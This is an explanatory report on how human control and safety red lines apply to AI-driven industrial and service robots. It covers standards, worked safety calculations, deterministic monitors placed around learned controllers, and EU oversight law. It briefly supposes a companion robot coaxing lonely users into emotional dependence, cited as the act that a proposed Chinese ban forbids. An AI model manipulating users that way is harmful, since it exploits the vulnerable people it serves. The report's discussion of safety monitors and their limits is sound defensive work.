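# What human control and safety red lines require of AI-driven robots

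## What the two principles say and which robots they cover

Governments now apply two principles, human control and safety red lines, to artificial intelligence, including the AI that moves machines. Human control means that identified people can decide what a system may do, change or stop what it is doing, and answer for it. A red line is an act, use or outcome that a rule forbids regardless of its benefits. Under ordinary safety law, makers instead weigh a risk and reduce it.

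Both principles apply to robots that run what engineers call embodied AI, which is software that senses, decides and acts through a body. These robots are either industrial or service robots. An industrial robot is a programmable manipulator used in production, usually inside a defined work area. A service robot does useful tasks for people outside industrial production, in places such as hospitals, shops and homes, often around untrained members of the public.

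### The principles as governments state them

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of parliament who question the prime minister, that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The account that the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for international agreement. Three of them concern openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors. The remaining one, on control, is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. For a robot, this raises three separate engineering problems: obeying people, making faults visible, and allowing people to intervene. A robot can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

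Burnham was talking about frontier AI, especially AI systems that could build better AI systems without people, and did not mention robots. According to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, he wants human control "at every level" of AI development and hopes the G20 countries will sign a compact in November 2027. The report contrasts his position with that of Donald Trump, who has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

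An earlier text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has more signatories. The President of the Republic of Finland published it on 21 September, and leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it. Its central sentence reads: "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment, asked governments for common standards and shared incident reports, and asked UN members to explore an institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Those thresholds are the closest the call comes to a red line, and nobody has yet defined them. Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that the call is not binding and sets no technical thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France had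 not signed it at its launch. The call does not mention robots either.

Chinese officials come closer to addressing physical machines. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July that AI "is moving from the digital world into the physical world". According to Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026), he then called for human oversight backed by laws, risk assessments, early warnings and emergency response.

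Of these officials, only Ma Shengkun, China's ambassador to Ukraine, paired the two principles when writing about automation. In *China's intelligent manufacturing leads AI worldwide for good and for all*, an article mostly about robots and factories, he wrote that AI should "remain under human control to safeguard the safety red line". In this wording, human control is the means of protecting the red line. But Ma did not say what the line forbids, and his article, which promotes Chinese industry, is not binding. To find out what the two principles require of a particular robot, readers have to look in standards, statutes and guidelines, which usually state them separately.

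### A duty to keep people in charge, and a ban on certain acts

Under a control duty, someone must have the training, information, authority and means to direct the robot and to stop it. An inspector can check most of this before the robot is used. A red line forbids certain actions by the robot or certain uses of it, and crossing it is a breach even if a competent supervisor watched and approved.

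A robot can meet the human control principle and still cross a safety red line, as a Chinese proposal for humanoid robots shows. The industry ministry wants a mandatory ethics standard that would bar humanoids from encouraging users to become emotionally dependent on them (Global Times, 2026). Humanoids would also have to identify themselves as robots the whole time they are switched on, and users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance. A companion robot could have a stop button within easy reach and a remote supervisor (a person who watches or helps robots from elsewhere) on duty day and night, and still break the ban by coaxing a lonely user into dependence. Human control would not protect the user from a supervisor who wanted that result because dependent users keep paying.

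The reverse case is probably more common. A warehouse vehicle carries boxes for a year without touching anyone, but no one on the night shift has the authority to stop it. Although the vehicle has done nothing forbidden, its deployer, the organisation that put it to use, has been in breach of any serious control duty since the first night.

Lawmakers can also combine the two principles into one. Burnham's "line in the sand" is the loss of control itself, so his red line and his control duty are the same rule. The EU's AI Act keeps them separate, covering human oversight for high-risk systems in one article and prohibited practices in another. An international campaign for AI red lines wants governments to agree on bans of their own.

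The idea of control is also harder to apply to robots because people often cannot reverse what a robot has done. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper about AI laboratories, takes control to mean having a person who can notice when something has gone badly wrong, contest the decision, halt the system and undo what was done, and who stands to lose something by failing to act. Most of this carries over to robots, but an operator who could restore a deleted file from a backup cannot undo a crushed hand. Control of robots therefore depends more on what people do beforehand.

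### From the welding cage to the living room

The machines called robots have little in common beyond motors and a computer. The five kinds below are typical, but individual products vary widely.

| Robot | Autonomy | Speed | Surroundings | People nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caged welding arm | Repeats a programmed path | Full production speed | Fenced cell with known parts | Trained operators and maintenance staff, outside the fence during work |
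| Collaborative arm | Programmed path, with some sensing of contact or distance | Slower, or with limited force, when someone is close | Bench or cell that people share | Workers with instruction in the task |
| Warehouse vehicle | Finds its way and avoids obstacles; fleet software assigns the jobs | Around walking pace, sometimes faster | Mapped aisles that change by the hour | Warehouse staff, delivery drivers, visitors |
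| Humanoid | From scripted movement to its own choice of actions | From slow handling to running | Spaces built for people | Anyone from factory staff to shoppers |
| Home-care robot | Interprets requests and adapts to a user | Slow, but sometimes in contact with the body | Cluttered, private, different in every home | Frail users, relatives and children, mostly without training |

The fence provides nearly all the control over the welding arm. Nobody has to watch the arm closely, because nobody can get within its reach while it runs, and opening the gate triggers a protective stop, which the safety system makes by itself. Without the fence, the arm needs another safeguard, such as a force limit, a sensor that detects people, or a person who pays attention. A home may have no fence, no trained staff and no supervisor present. Speed is also a poor guide to danger there, because a robot that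 helps someone out of bed moves slowly but can still drop them.

An opinion article in Fair Observer frames the general point in terms of operating limits, meaning the places, tasks and conditions for which people have assessed a robot. A robot that performs well in a controlled warehouse may not be safe in a hospital corridor. The article lists factors these limits should cover, including lighting, terrain, network availability, crowd density and the user's abilities. A robot outside its limits should slow down, enter a safe state or request qualified help. The article also makes the fair complaint that delivery, warehouse and care robots may fall under different rules although they raise similar questions about control.

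Some rules do not cover every robot in the table. According to IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*, China's guidelines for robot research concern "intelligent" robots that perceive, decide and act in unstructured or changing environments. They therefore seem to exclude a welding arm that follows a fixed path.

That arm is still closer to the typical robot than a humanoid is. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots working in factories worldwide in 2024. According to Ma, China has 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers and produced 18.58 million service robots in 2025, presumably including household machines such as robot vacuum cleaners. Humanoids are much fewer, but their numbers are rising fast. Ma reports that global shipments passed 13,000 in 2025, with nearly 80 per cent coming from Chinese companies.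 China alone produced more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, and a ministry official quoted by Global Times expected more than 100,000 for the full year. Output and shipments are different measures, and neither measures how many humanoids do useful work among people.

### What changed with learned controllers

An engineer programs a conventional robot with explicit instructions, such as to move to a point at a set speed, close the gripper or wait for a signal. The same inputs produce the same motion. A safety assessor can read the program, list the states the machine can be in and test the dangerous ones. When something goes wrong, an engineer can usually find the faulty instruction and change it.

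A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data, which lets it cope with variation that written rules can't handle. *製造業AI化加速 決策治理同步升級*, an article on AI in manufacturing from the Taiwanese trade publication 網管人, describes a foundry where a robot arm has to pick up sand cores amid heat, dust and unsteady light. The cores differ in size, weight, which side faces up and how high they are stacked. Fixed rules and conventional machine vision handle this badly. Engineers trained a recognition system on images, some generated to imitate different lighting, and the arm could then pick up the cores.

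In that foundry AI helps the arm see, but the change is larger when AI also helps decide how the arm moves. The chief technology officer of NexCOBOT, a maker of robot controllers, told 網管人 that factories used to run two separate computers, one for AI vision and one for conventional motion control, and that this separation has begun to break down in the past two years. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements, now take part in planning and control. He also cautioned that many of the fluent humanoid performances in the news still come from traditional motion control, so people can learn little about how a robot decides from how lifelike it looks.

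He worries that an AI model's output is probabilistic, while functional safety (the discipline of making protective systems work when needed) was developed around predictable logic. He proposes three layers. An AI "brain" interprets the scene and plans the task, a "cerebellum" calculates the motion within milliseconds, and a separate "safety brain" with the highest priority runs on deterministic logic and can intervene by itself. His company sells safety controllers, so he has a commercial interest in this design, but the problem he describes is real.

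Testing gets harder because autonomous systems may meet an enormous range of conditions, and the Fair Observer article cites work by the US standards institute NIST on why complete test coverage is so difficult. Repair gets harder too, since retraining a controller to remove one fault can alter behaviour that was fine before. A robot that keeps learning after approval may also come to behave differently from how it did when assessors tested it. Báo Mới's *Khi robot ngày càng tự chủ, ai sẽ nắm quyền kiểm soát?* observed that learning helps the robots that China's guidelines address to handle complex situations but also makes them harder to predict.

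### In the loop, on the loop, in command

People can have three roles in overseeing a machine that makes some decisions itself. A person in the loop approves each action before the machine takes it. A person on the loop watches the machine act and can intervene. A person in command sets the goals and limits and decides whether to use the machine at all, but may not always be watching.

Security robots need human approval for some decisions but not others, so it makes more sense to assess human control for each decision than for the robot as a whole. According to Observer's *Why Robots Observe, But Humans Still Decide* (2026), Boston Dynamics' robot dogs patrol American data centres and report anomalies, and people decide on any response. Police in Nottinghamshire are testing a robot dog that would enter an armed siege first, with officers making every decision about force. According to the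 commentary, such robots make no decisions of their own, but its examples include a patrol robot in Dubai that moves by itself through crowds and a robot in the Chinese city of Wuhu that directs traffic, which goes well beyond observing. People are in the loop for the use of force and at best on the loop for the robots' movement.

Keeping a person in the loop is meaningful only for actions large and slow enough for that person to judge. A nurse can approve "lift this patient now", and that approval covers thousands of small corrections she will never see. The controller recalculates its motor commands every few milliseconds, too fast for anyone to approve each one, so control over them depends on limits that someone set earlier.

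Political language tends not to distinguish clearly between the three positions. Xi compared AI to a powerful horse that needs a rider to control its direction. This is closest to command, since a rider chooses the route and leaves the footing to the horse. Under the principles that King Charles set out with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others on 4 December 2026, humans keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions, as Khaleej Times reported in *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Burnham's "step in" describes someone on the loop. A robot's design could satisfy one of these formulas but fail another.

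### Where the views part

Machine-safety engineers tend to see control as limits on speed, force and space that people build into the robot before it starts. Many lawyers and regulators, particularly in Europe, think control requires a competent person who understands the robot well enough to override it. Chinese regulators stress final authority, under which a robot may decide a great deal as long as people authorise it and can take back control. McKee and others who start from responsibility think control requires a person who answers for the outcome. Critics object that such people often just take the blame for machines they could not have controlled. Advocates of red lines hold that some acts should be prohibited however good the supervision is.

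Much of this disagreement depends on facts. An overseer with a stop button is of much use only if people can notice a fault and act in the time a moving machine leaves them. Final authority to halt a robot offers less protection if halting could itself injure someone, as it might when the robot is holding a patient's weight. Bans and duties both depend on whether anyone can detect a breach and hold the responsible party accountable. Another question is how much to ask of the human, which other regulated fields faced long before robots began to learn.

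## Control as limits built into the machine

Machine-safety engineers see control as limits that people set before a robot starts. They want protection that works when nobody is paying attention, so hardware and simple software enforce the limits on every cycle. Factories have long used this approach, and its rules are very detailed.

### How the fence became standard

On 25 January 1979, the automated parts store at a Ford plant in Michigan malfunctioned, and Robert Williams, aged 25, climbed into the racks to fetch parts by hand. A one-ton transfer vehicle was still running, and its arm crushed him from behind. Half an hour passed before anyone found his body. According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, the plant had a tagging procedure for work around the robots, but nobody had taught it to Williams.

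In 1981, Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over a robot's safety fence and accidentally set the robot moving, and its arm killed him. The fence had an interlock that cut the robot's power when someone opened the fence, but his colleagues did not know this and could only watch. In 1984, an American die-casting operator got around a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor and was crushed by the back end of the robot, which he apparently thought was safe. He had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

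Training had not protected the American operator, and Urada's interlock protected only people who used the gate. Engineers therefore rank protective measures by how little they depend on what people remember or choose to do. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), makes this ranking law. A manufacturer must first design hazards out, then add guards and other protective devices against those that remain, and only then warn users of the remaining risks and specify the training they need.

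Fences with interlocked gates fit this order well and became standard for large robot arms. Hackaday reports at least 61 American deaths involving industrial robots between 1992 and 2015. That is a small number for 24 years, but we can infer little about the accident rate without knowing how many hours people spent near the machines.

### Working without a fence

The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has two parts, both revised in 2025. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot as its maker sells it and treats it as an incomplete machine. That makes sense because nobody can fully judge an arm's dangers before it has a tool and a job. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), covers the finished installation from design to disposal. The integrator, the company that assembles the installation, assesses the risks by listing the ways the robot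 could hurt someone and estimating how severe and how likely each injury is. It then adds a protective measure and repeats the assessment until the remaining risk is tolerable.

The United States adopted both parts in full through *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (2025), usually called R15.06-2025, from the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an industry body. The US standard also has a third part on the daily use of robot cells, which Robotics and Automation News (2026) noted had received less formal guidance than design or integration. This addition matters because Williams and Urada both died after stepping in when something had interrupted normal production. In September 2026, A3 completed a similar series for industrial mobile robots with a standard on users' responsibilities, as Automation World reported in *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series*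 (2026).

Much of the new detail in R15.06 concerns safety functions, the parts of a control system whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. The 2025 edition has more than 30, compared with two or three in the 2012 edition, according to ISHN's *Updated standard for industrial robots covers safety offers clarification*. Many are most useful where people and robots share a space, which they can do in four ways.

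In a monitored standstill, the robot stays powered but still while someone is within reach, and a safety function intervenes if it moves. The Robot Report's *Updated ANSI/A3 standards address industrial robot safety* (2025) lists "monitored standstill" among the changes. The term replaces "safety-rated monitored stop", which was easy to confuse with the act of stopping. With hand guiding, a worker leads the arm by a handle or similar device, and the arm moves only while being guided. Speed and separation monitoring keeps a minimum distance between the person and the moving robot. Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people but limits how hard. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, explains that the rules for hand guiding, separation monitoring and force limiting used to be in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and are now part of ISO 10218-2.

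Force limits depend on the part of the body the robot contacts, because a thigh tolerates a harder knock than a face. Designers assess trapping and free impact separately, because a hand trapped against a table cannot move away as a free hand can.

Some simple physics turns a force limit into a speed limit. Treat the body part as a spring with stiffness *k*, and combine the moving masses of the robot and the body part into one effective mass *m*. If the spring absorbs all the energy of the impact, the highest permissible speed is

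*v* = *F* / √(*mk*)

where *F* is the force limit. Suppose, with round numbers chosen for illustration, that *F* is 150 newtons, *k* is 30,000 newtons per metre and *m* is 3 kilograms. The arm may then move at 0.5 metres per second. For a body region with half the force limit and the same stiffness, it may move at only 0.25.

A robot may press equally hard with a sponge or a blade, but the blade concentrates the force on a tiny area, so designers have to limit pressure as well as force. Because safety depends on the tool as well as the arm, it is misleading to call the arm itself "collaborative". ISHN reports that the standard's developers are moving away from the term "cobot".

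### Working out a separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring requires a minimum distance between the robot and a person. The distance must be long enough for the robot to stop before a person walking towards it could reach it, even if the person never notices the robot.

Standards commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. A robot moving towards that person at 1.0 metre per second might need 0.1 seconds for its sensors and control system to react, and another 0.3 seconds to brake to a stop. The person keeps walking and covers 0.64 metres in those 0.4 seconds. The robot travels 0.10 metres before it starts to brake. If it slows down evenly, its average speed while braking is half its starting speed, so it covers another 0.15 metres.

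The designer then adds 0.30 metres because a hand may reach into the space before the sensor detects it and because no sensor measures position exactly. The total is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 1.19 metres. If anyone comes closer than that while the robot is moving at this speed, it has to begin a protective stop.

Small design changes have large effects. The table compares the example with a robot whose sensing takes 0.2 seconds longer, and with one that moves at half the speed but brakes just as hard.

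| | Worked example | Slower sensing | Half the robot speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.1 s |
| Braking time | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 0.15 s |
| Person walks | 0.64 m | 0.96 m | 0.40 m |
| Robot moves before braking | 0.10 m | 0.30 m | 0.05 m |
| Robot moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| Allowance | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Distance needed | 1.19 m | 1.71 m | 0.79 m |

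An extra fifth of a second of delay in the protective stop requires another half metre of floor space. This is a practical reason to keep slow image-processing models out of the stop. It also explains why engineers are reluctant to put a human supervisor there, since people react even more slowly.

The calculation protects people only if its assumptions hold. Someone running moves faster than someone walking, and a robot carrying a heavy load may take longer to stop. The integrator has to foresee such cases, because the safety function uses the distance it was given.

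### Service robots and humanoids

ISO 10218 does not apply to service robots, healthcare robots or consumer products. Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482, whose current edition dates from 2014. A draft revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), shows how much the engineering requirements depend on where a robot is used. It sets requirements for keeping a robot upright while it travels or carries a load, riding in lifts, physical contact during normal use, and making people aware that a robot is near. It adds requirements for cybersecurity and data protection, and has a separate chapter on wearable robots, such as frames that support a user's limbs.

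The draft also qualifies the factory figures. It refers to ISO 13855, the standard on how fast people and parts of their bodies approach a machine, and adds in a footnote that designers must consider whether the data suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". A care-home resident may walk far more slowly than 1.6 metres per second, which gives the robot more time to stop, but she may also fall towards it, and a walking speed does not account for falls.

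By June 2026 ISO had registered the standard's final draft for formal approval, the last stage before publication. The standard will exclude many robots that people would call service robots, including medical devices, toys, flying robots, anything faster than 20 kilometres per hour, and the driverless industrial trucks and cleaning robots that other standards cover.

Neither the industrial nor the service standards fully cover humanoids. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reported in February 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively and can fall over when they lose power. Publication is planned for around May 2028. Chinese companies already build humanoids by the tens of thousands, and for at least another year makers will have to combine older standards with their own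 risk assessments.

### Failure rates and learned controllers

A limit protects people only if the device enforcing it works, so designers have to show how reliable each safety function is. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related parts of control systems, grades reliability in performance levels from a to e. At level d, dangerous failures occur at an average rate of between one per ten million hours and one per million hours. The higher rate is about one failure in 114 years of continuous running. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to protect anyone, as when a fault in a speed limiter lets the robot go too fast. The level also depends on how the circuit is built and whether it can detect its own faults.

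The earlier edition of ISO 10218 often required level d regardless of the robot or the job, as the sensor maker SICK explains in *More safety for humans and machines*. Designers now set a level for each function according to the risk. IBF Solutions says level b is usually enough for a new class of very weak robots.

By comparison, suppose a learned controller makes one decision a second, or 3,600 an hour, and one output in 10,000 is unsafe. It would produce 0.36 unsafe outputs an hour, or one about every 2 hours and 47 minutes. This rate is 360,000 times the upper limit for level d, although 99.99 per cent accuracy would be impressive in many uses of AI.

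The comparison makes the controller look worse than it is, because not every unsafe output is a dangerous failure. An arm may swing too fast when nobody is within reach, or the next decision, a second later, may correct a bad one before the robot has moved far. The performance level also describes how often the safety function fails, and an unsafe command from the main controller does no harm if that function works and blocks it.

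But the controller is still not good enough to protect people on its own. Even if only one unsafe output in a thousand came at a moment when it could injure someone, the rate of such outputs would be 360 times the limit. The errors may also cluster, since a controller that fails to recognise a person crouching in dark clothes may keep failing until the person moves.

Testing is a slow way to show that dangerous failures are rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they occur less than once in a million hours, a team would need about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night could accumulate those hours in about four months, provided nobody updated the software and the robots met the conditions they would face later.

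### A simple monitor around the learned part

Designers therefore usually let the learned controller run the task and put a simpler monitor between it and the motors. The monitor checks each movement the controller commands against fixed limits on speed, position, force or distance. If the movement would break a limit, the monitor reduces the command or triggers a protective stop. The "safety brain" that NexCOBOT's chief technology officer proposed is one such design.

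If the monitor meets level d and blocks every unsafe command while it works, people are exposed to unsafe commands only after it fails, which happens at most about once in a million hours. The learned controller could make ten times as many mistakes without changing that figure much. Engineers can verify the monitor thoroughly because it does so little, and they do not have to repeat that work after retraining the controller, so long as the robot's speed, load and braking stay within the limits they assumed.

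The most detailed international guidance on this is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India has reissued unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It sorts AI technology into three classes by how far engineers can assure its safety. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no known methods yet reduce the risk enough. Deep-learning models probably belong to Class II or III.

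TR 5469 also sorts AI by its role. Under usage level A1, AI can make decisions inside the safety system, and no known method makes a Class III model acceptable there. Under level D, AI has no part in the safety function and is separated from it well enough not to affect it. Designers can then rely on conventional safety methods whatever the class of AI. Level D is also the only level at which the classification allows a model to keep learning during operation.

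A robot with a monitor may still be at level C rather than level D. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. A controller that trips its monitor every three hours may well be at level C. Such frequent trips would also tempt a shift manager to loosen the limits or switch the monitor off, bypassing a safeguard as Urada did when he went over the fence.

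Choosing the limits is hard as well. TR 5469 calls a monitor that holds AI within fixed bounds a "safety cage" and warns that simple bounds can restrict the AI so much that it merely imitates the limiter, which removes the reason for using AI. If the limits are too loose, the monitor may intervene too late, because a moving robot cannot stop at once. The monitor has to act while the robot can still reach a safe state, which requires a calculation like the one for separation distance. A barrier function, a more exact tool from control theory, defines a set of safe states and restricts commands so that the robot cannot leave it. These sets tend to be conservative, so the robot may slow down or stop more often than it needs to.

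The monitor also needs something simple to measure. A joint sensor can measure speed and a laser scanner can measure distance, but telling whether a shape under a blanket is a pillow or a leg usually requires more machine learning. TR 5469 allows AI in a monitor, but the monitor's designers then have to show that it is sufficiently independent of the system it checks. Two networks trained on the same images could easily miss the same leg. TR 5469 adds that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence, so a monitor cannot simply rely on the model's own confidence estimate.

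TR 5469 is guidance and sets no binding requirements. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission are replacing it with a series of technical specifications, TS 22440. According to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 2, like TR 5469, includes conventional safety functions that protect people from a system using AI. The series will also cover how security threats affect safety. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will give worked examples. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

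### What the EU requires of machines that change themselves

Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions as part of its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during the machine's learning phase. For example, a warehouse robot may learn a quicker route, but neither the robot nor the warehouse manager may reduce the distance it must keep from people.

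The regulation adds three requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. These systems must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. They must allow data about safety-related decisions in software-based safety systems to be recorded, and the data must remain available for a year. People must also be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The movement space is easy to test with a tape measure and a scanner, but the defined task is harder to test, because a general-purpose humanoid is valuable for doing tasks its maker did not define.

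The same annex also limits how much safety depends on human vigilance. Designers should avoid creating monitoring work "that requires lengthy concentration". Emergency stops must back up other safeguards, not replace them. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour should also tell its operators, in a way they can understand, what it is about to do and why.

But for self-driving mobile machines, the regulation also provides for a supervisor. *The new machinery regulation is published*, by the European farm machinery makers' association CEMA, summarises these rules. The machine sends the supervisor information and alerts, and the supervisor can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. The machine must also travel safely within a defined working area, which its makers can secure with physical borders or obstacle detection. The supervisor therefore works within limits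 set by others and mostly handles exceptions.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it remains uncertain which machines count. Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues that the term covers much more than many technologists would assume. A robot that keeps learning at work seems clearly covered. The difficult case is a common design, a controller that learned everything in the laboratory and then stayed fixed. The answer affects costs because, according to the European Parliament's summary, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. This gives makers another reason to keep the monitor conventional.

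The regulation excludes machines built specially for military or police use, and household appliances that come under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. Some home robots may count as such appliances, although untrained people are most likely to meet robots at home.

### The wrong medicine

The main objection to this view is that limits on force and distance miss harms that involve no dangerous movement. A care robot can give a resident another patient's heart tablets while moving slowly, keeping its distance from everyone and holding out the cup with a gentle grip, and every monitor would report normal operation.

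Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as collisions and falls. Fewer addressed cybersecurity, standards or social and ethical effects. This suggests that engineers have better tools for preventing collisions than for preventing a robot from handing over the wrong tablet, though it does not prove that they ignore such errors. The draft of ISO 13482 also addresses the wider problem, with a clause on autonomous decisions and actions that covers safe design, protective measures and verification.

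Engineers can reply that their method also covers hazards that don't involve force. A risk assessment can list "resident receives the wrong medicine" as a hazardous event, just as it lists a crushed finger. The designer can then keep the tablets in a locked drawer that opens only when a scanner has matched the packet, the resident's wristband and the prescription. The learned controller cannot open the drawer, whatever commands it issues. This monitor is about as simple as an interlock on a gate and requires no medical knowledge. Engineers could also fairly say that drug safety already has its own rules and specialists, which a standard for robot motion should not replace.

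The reply works when someone can foresee the harm and describe it in terms that a simple device can check, such as whether barcodes match. But if a resident is unusually drowsy one evening, her prescribed sleeping tablet may be dangerous, and the drawer will still open because the packet, wristband and prescription all match. A monitor that could notice and interpret her condition would need many of the learned controller's abilities, and would probably bring back the error rates it was meant to contain. The designer can make the robot wait for a nurse's approval before it hands over a sedative, but the protection then depends on whether the nurse knows enough to refuse.

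## Control as a competent person who can override the machine

Human oversight is a legal duty to have people monitor a system and be able to intervene. Its defenders argue that designers cannot foresee everything a robot will meet, so someone has to understand the robot, notice when it goes wrong, and be able to disregard or stop it. They point to situations like that of a nurse who sees that a care-home resident is unusually drowsy and withholds a sleeping tablet, even though the packet, wristband and prescription all match.

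Learned controllers strengthen this argument. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification known as TS 8200, notes that nobody can fully determine a deep-learning model's possible outputs in advance. A robot that uses such a model may always have states that its designers never identified. The overseer did not foresee them either, but she only has to recognise that something is wrong. That is easy when a robot carrying laundry heads into an operating theatre, but hard when its brakes have weakened slightly.

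Careful defenders of human override want it in addition to the engineers' limits. Fair Observer's article calls for an overseer with training, enough information to recognise a problem, authority to intervene, and a stop or override that works under pressure, but it acknowledges that supervision alone is not an adequate safeguard when a machine acts faster than people can respond. *Recital 73* of the EU AI Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains the Act's oversight duty and similarly calls for both built-in limits that the system cannot override and a system that responds to its operator.

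### What Article 14 asks of the design

Article 14 imposes this duty for "high-risk" AI systems. Under the current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider (the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name) must design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use.

Under the second paragraph, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights during both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider therefore has to consider, for example, staff who pile linen on a delivery robot and block its camera. Oversight matters particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness.

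Under the third paragraph, oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Where technically feasible, the provider builds some of them into the product, such as a stop button or an alarm for a blocked sensor. It identifies others for the deployer to carry out, such as having a trained person on every shift. The provider may use either kind or both.

The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

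- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

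Most of this list suits software that gives advice better than robots. A doctor can disregard a program's recommendation, and nothing happens until she acts. A robot's output is usually a movement that has already begun, so an overseer has to know what the robot is about to do next to interpret it, and has to act before the movement ends to override it. The duty to be aware of automation bias is also weak, since an overseer can know that people trust machines too readily and still do it. Experiments on attention give some idea of how often that happens.

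The fifth paragraph of Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification by a remote biometric system, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. No other part of the article sets a number of people, so a robot that lifts patients needs no second person under it, even though a mistake could injure someone within seconds.

### What the employer has to add

Good controls are of little use without a competent person to operate them, so the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority is easy to overlook. Even a trained warehouse worker who knows exactly when a vehicle is not working properly may fear a reprimand for stopping it during a busy shift.

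Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, employers must tell workers and their representatives.

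According to an article by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, oversight documentation is often missing. Teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. A chart that names a ward manager as responsible for a robot doesn't show whether she has ever stopped one, or whether anyone covers for her at night.

### Response times, staffing and proof

Neither article sets a maximum response time, a limit on how many robots one person may oversee, a qualification for the overseer, or a minimum success rate for oversight. They leave these out because the same rules apply to software that ranks job applicants and to robots that operate on people, and no single figure could suit both. Article 14 instead requires oversight measures to match the risk.

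A deployer may not learn whether its arrangements were adequate until after an accident. Suppose a provider's instructions require "a trained operator" to supervise each robot, and a hospital gives one operator ten robots. Article 26 leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's measures. If each robot needs three minutes of help twice an hour, the operator will spend the whole hour helping and have no time to monitor the robots. The provider could still point out that its instructions required a trained operator, and the hospital could say that it supplied one.

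IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says that if the technology causes harm, it will matter how closely people followed the provider's instructions. That gives providers a reason to write demanding instructions, including ones that operators could not follow on a normal shift. The duty would be much easier to check if providers specified the number of robots per operator and how long each operator has to respond.

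### Which robots the duties reach, and from when

Under the Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include emotion recognition and certain decisions about workers. For products, Article 6(1) sets two conditions. The AI must be a product covered by listed EU product laws or a safety component of one, and the product must require assessment by an outside body.

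Most robots would come under the AI Act's high-risk rules by the product route. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that route when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, but almost none of them apply to products in Section B, where the product's own law has to supply the requirements. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, describes the machinery change as a late amendment that remained contentious for a long time.

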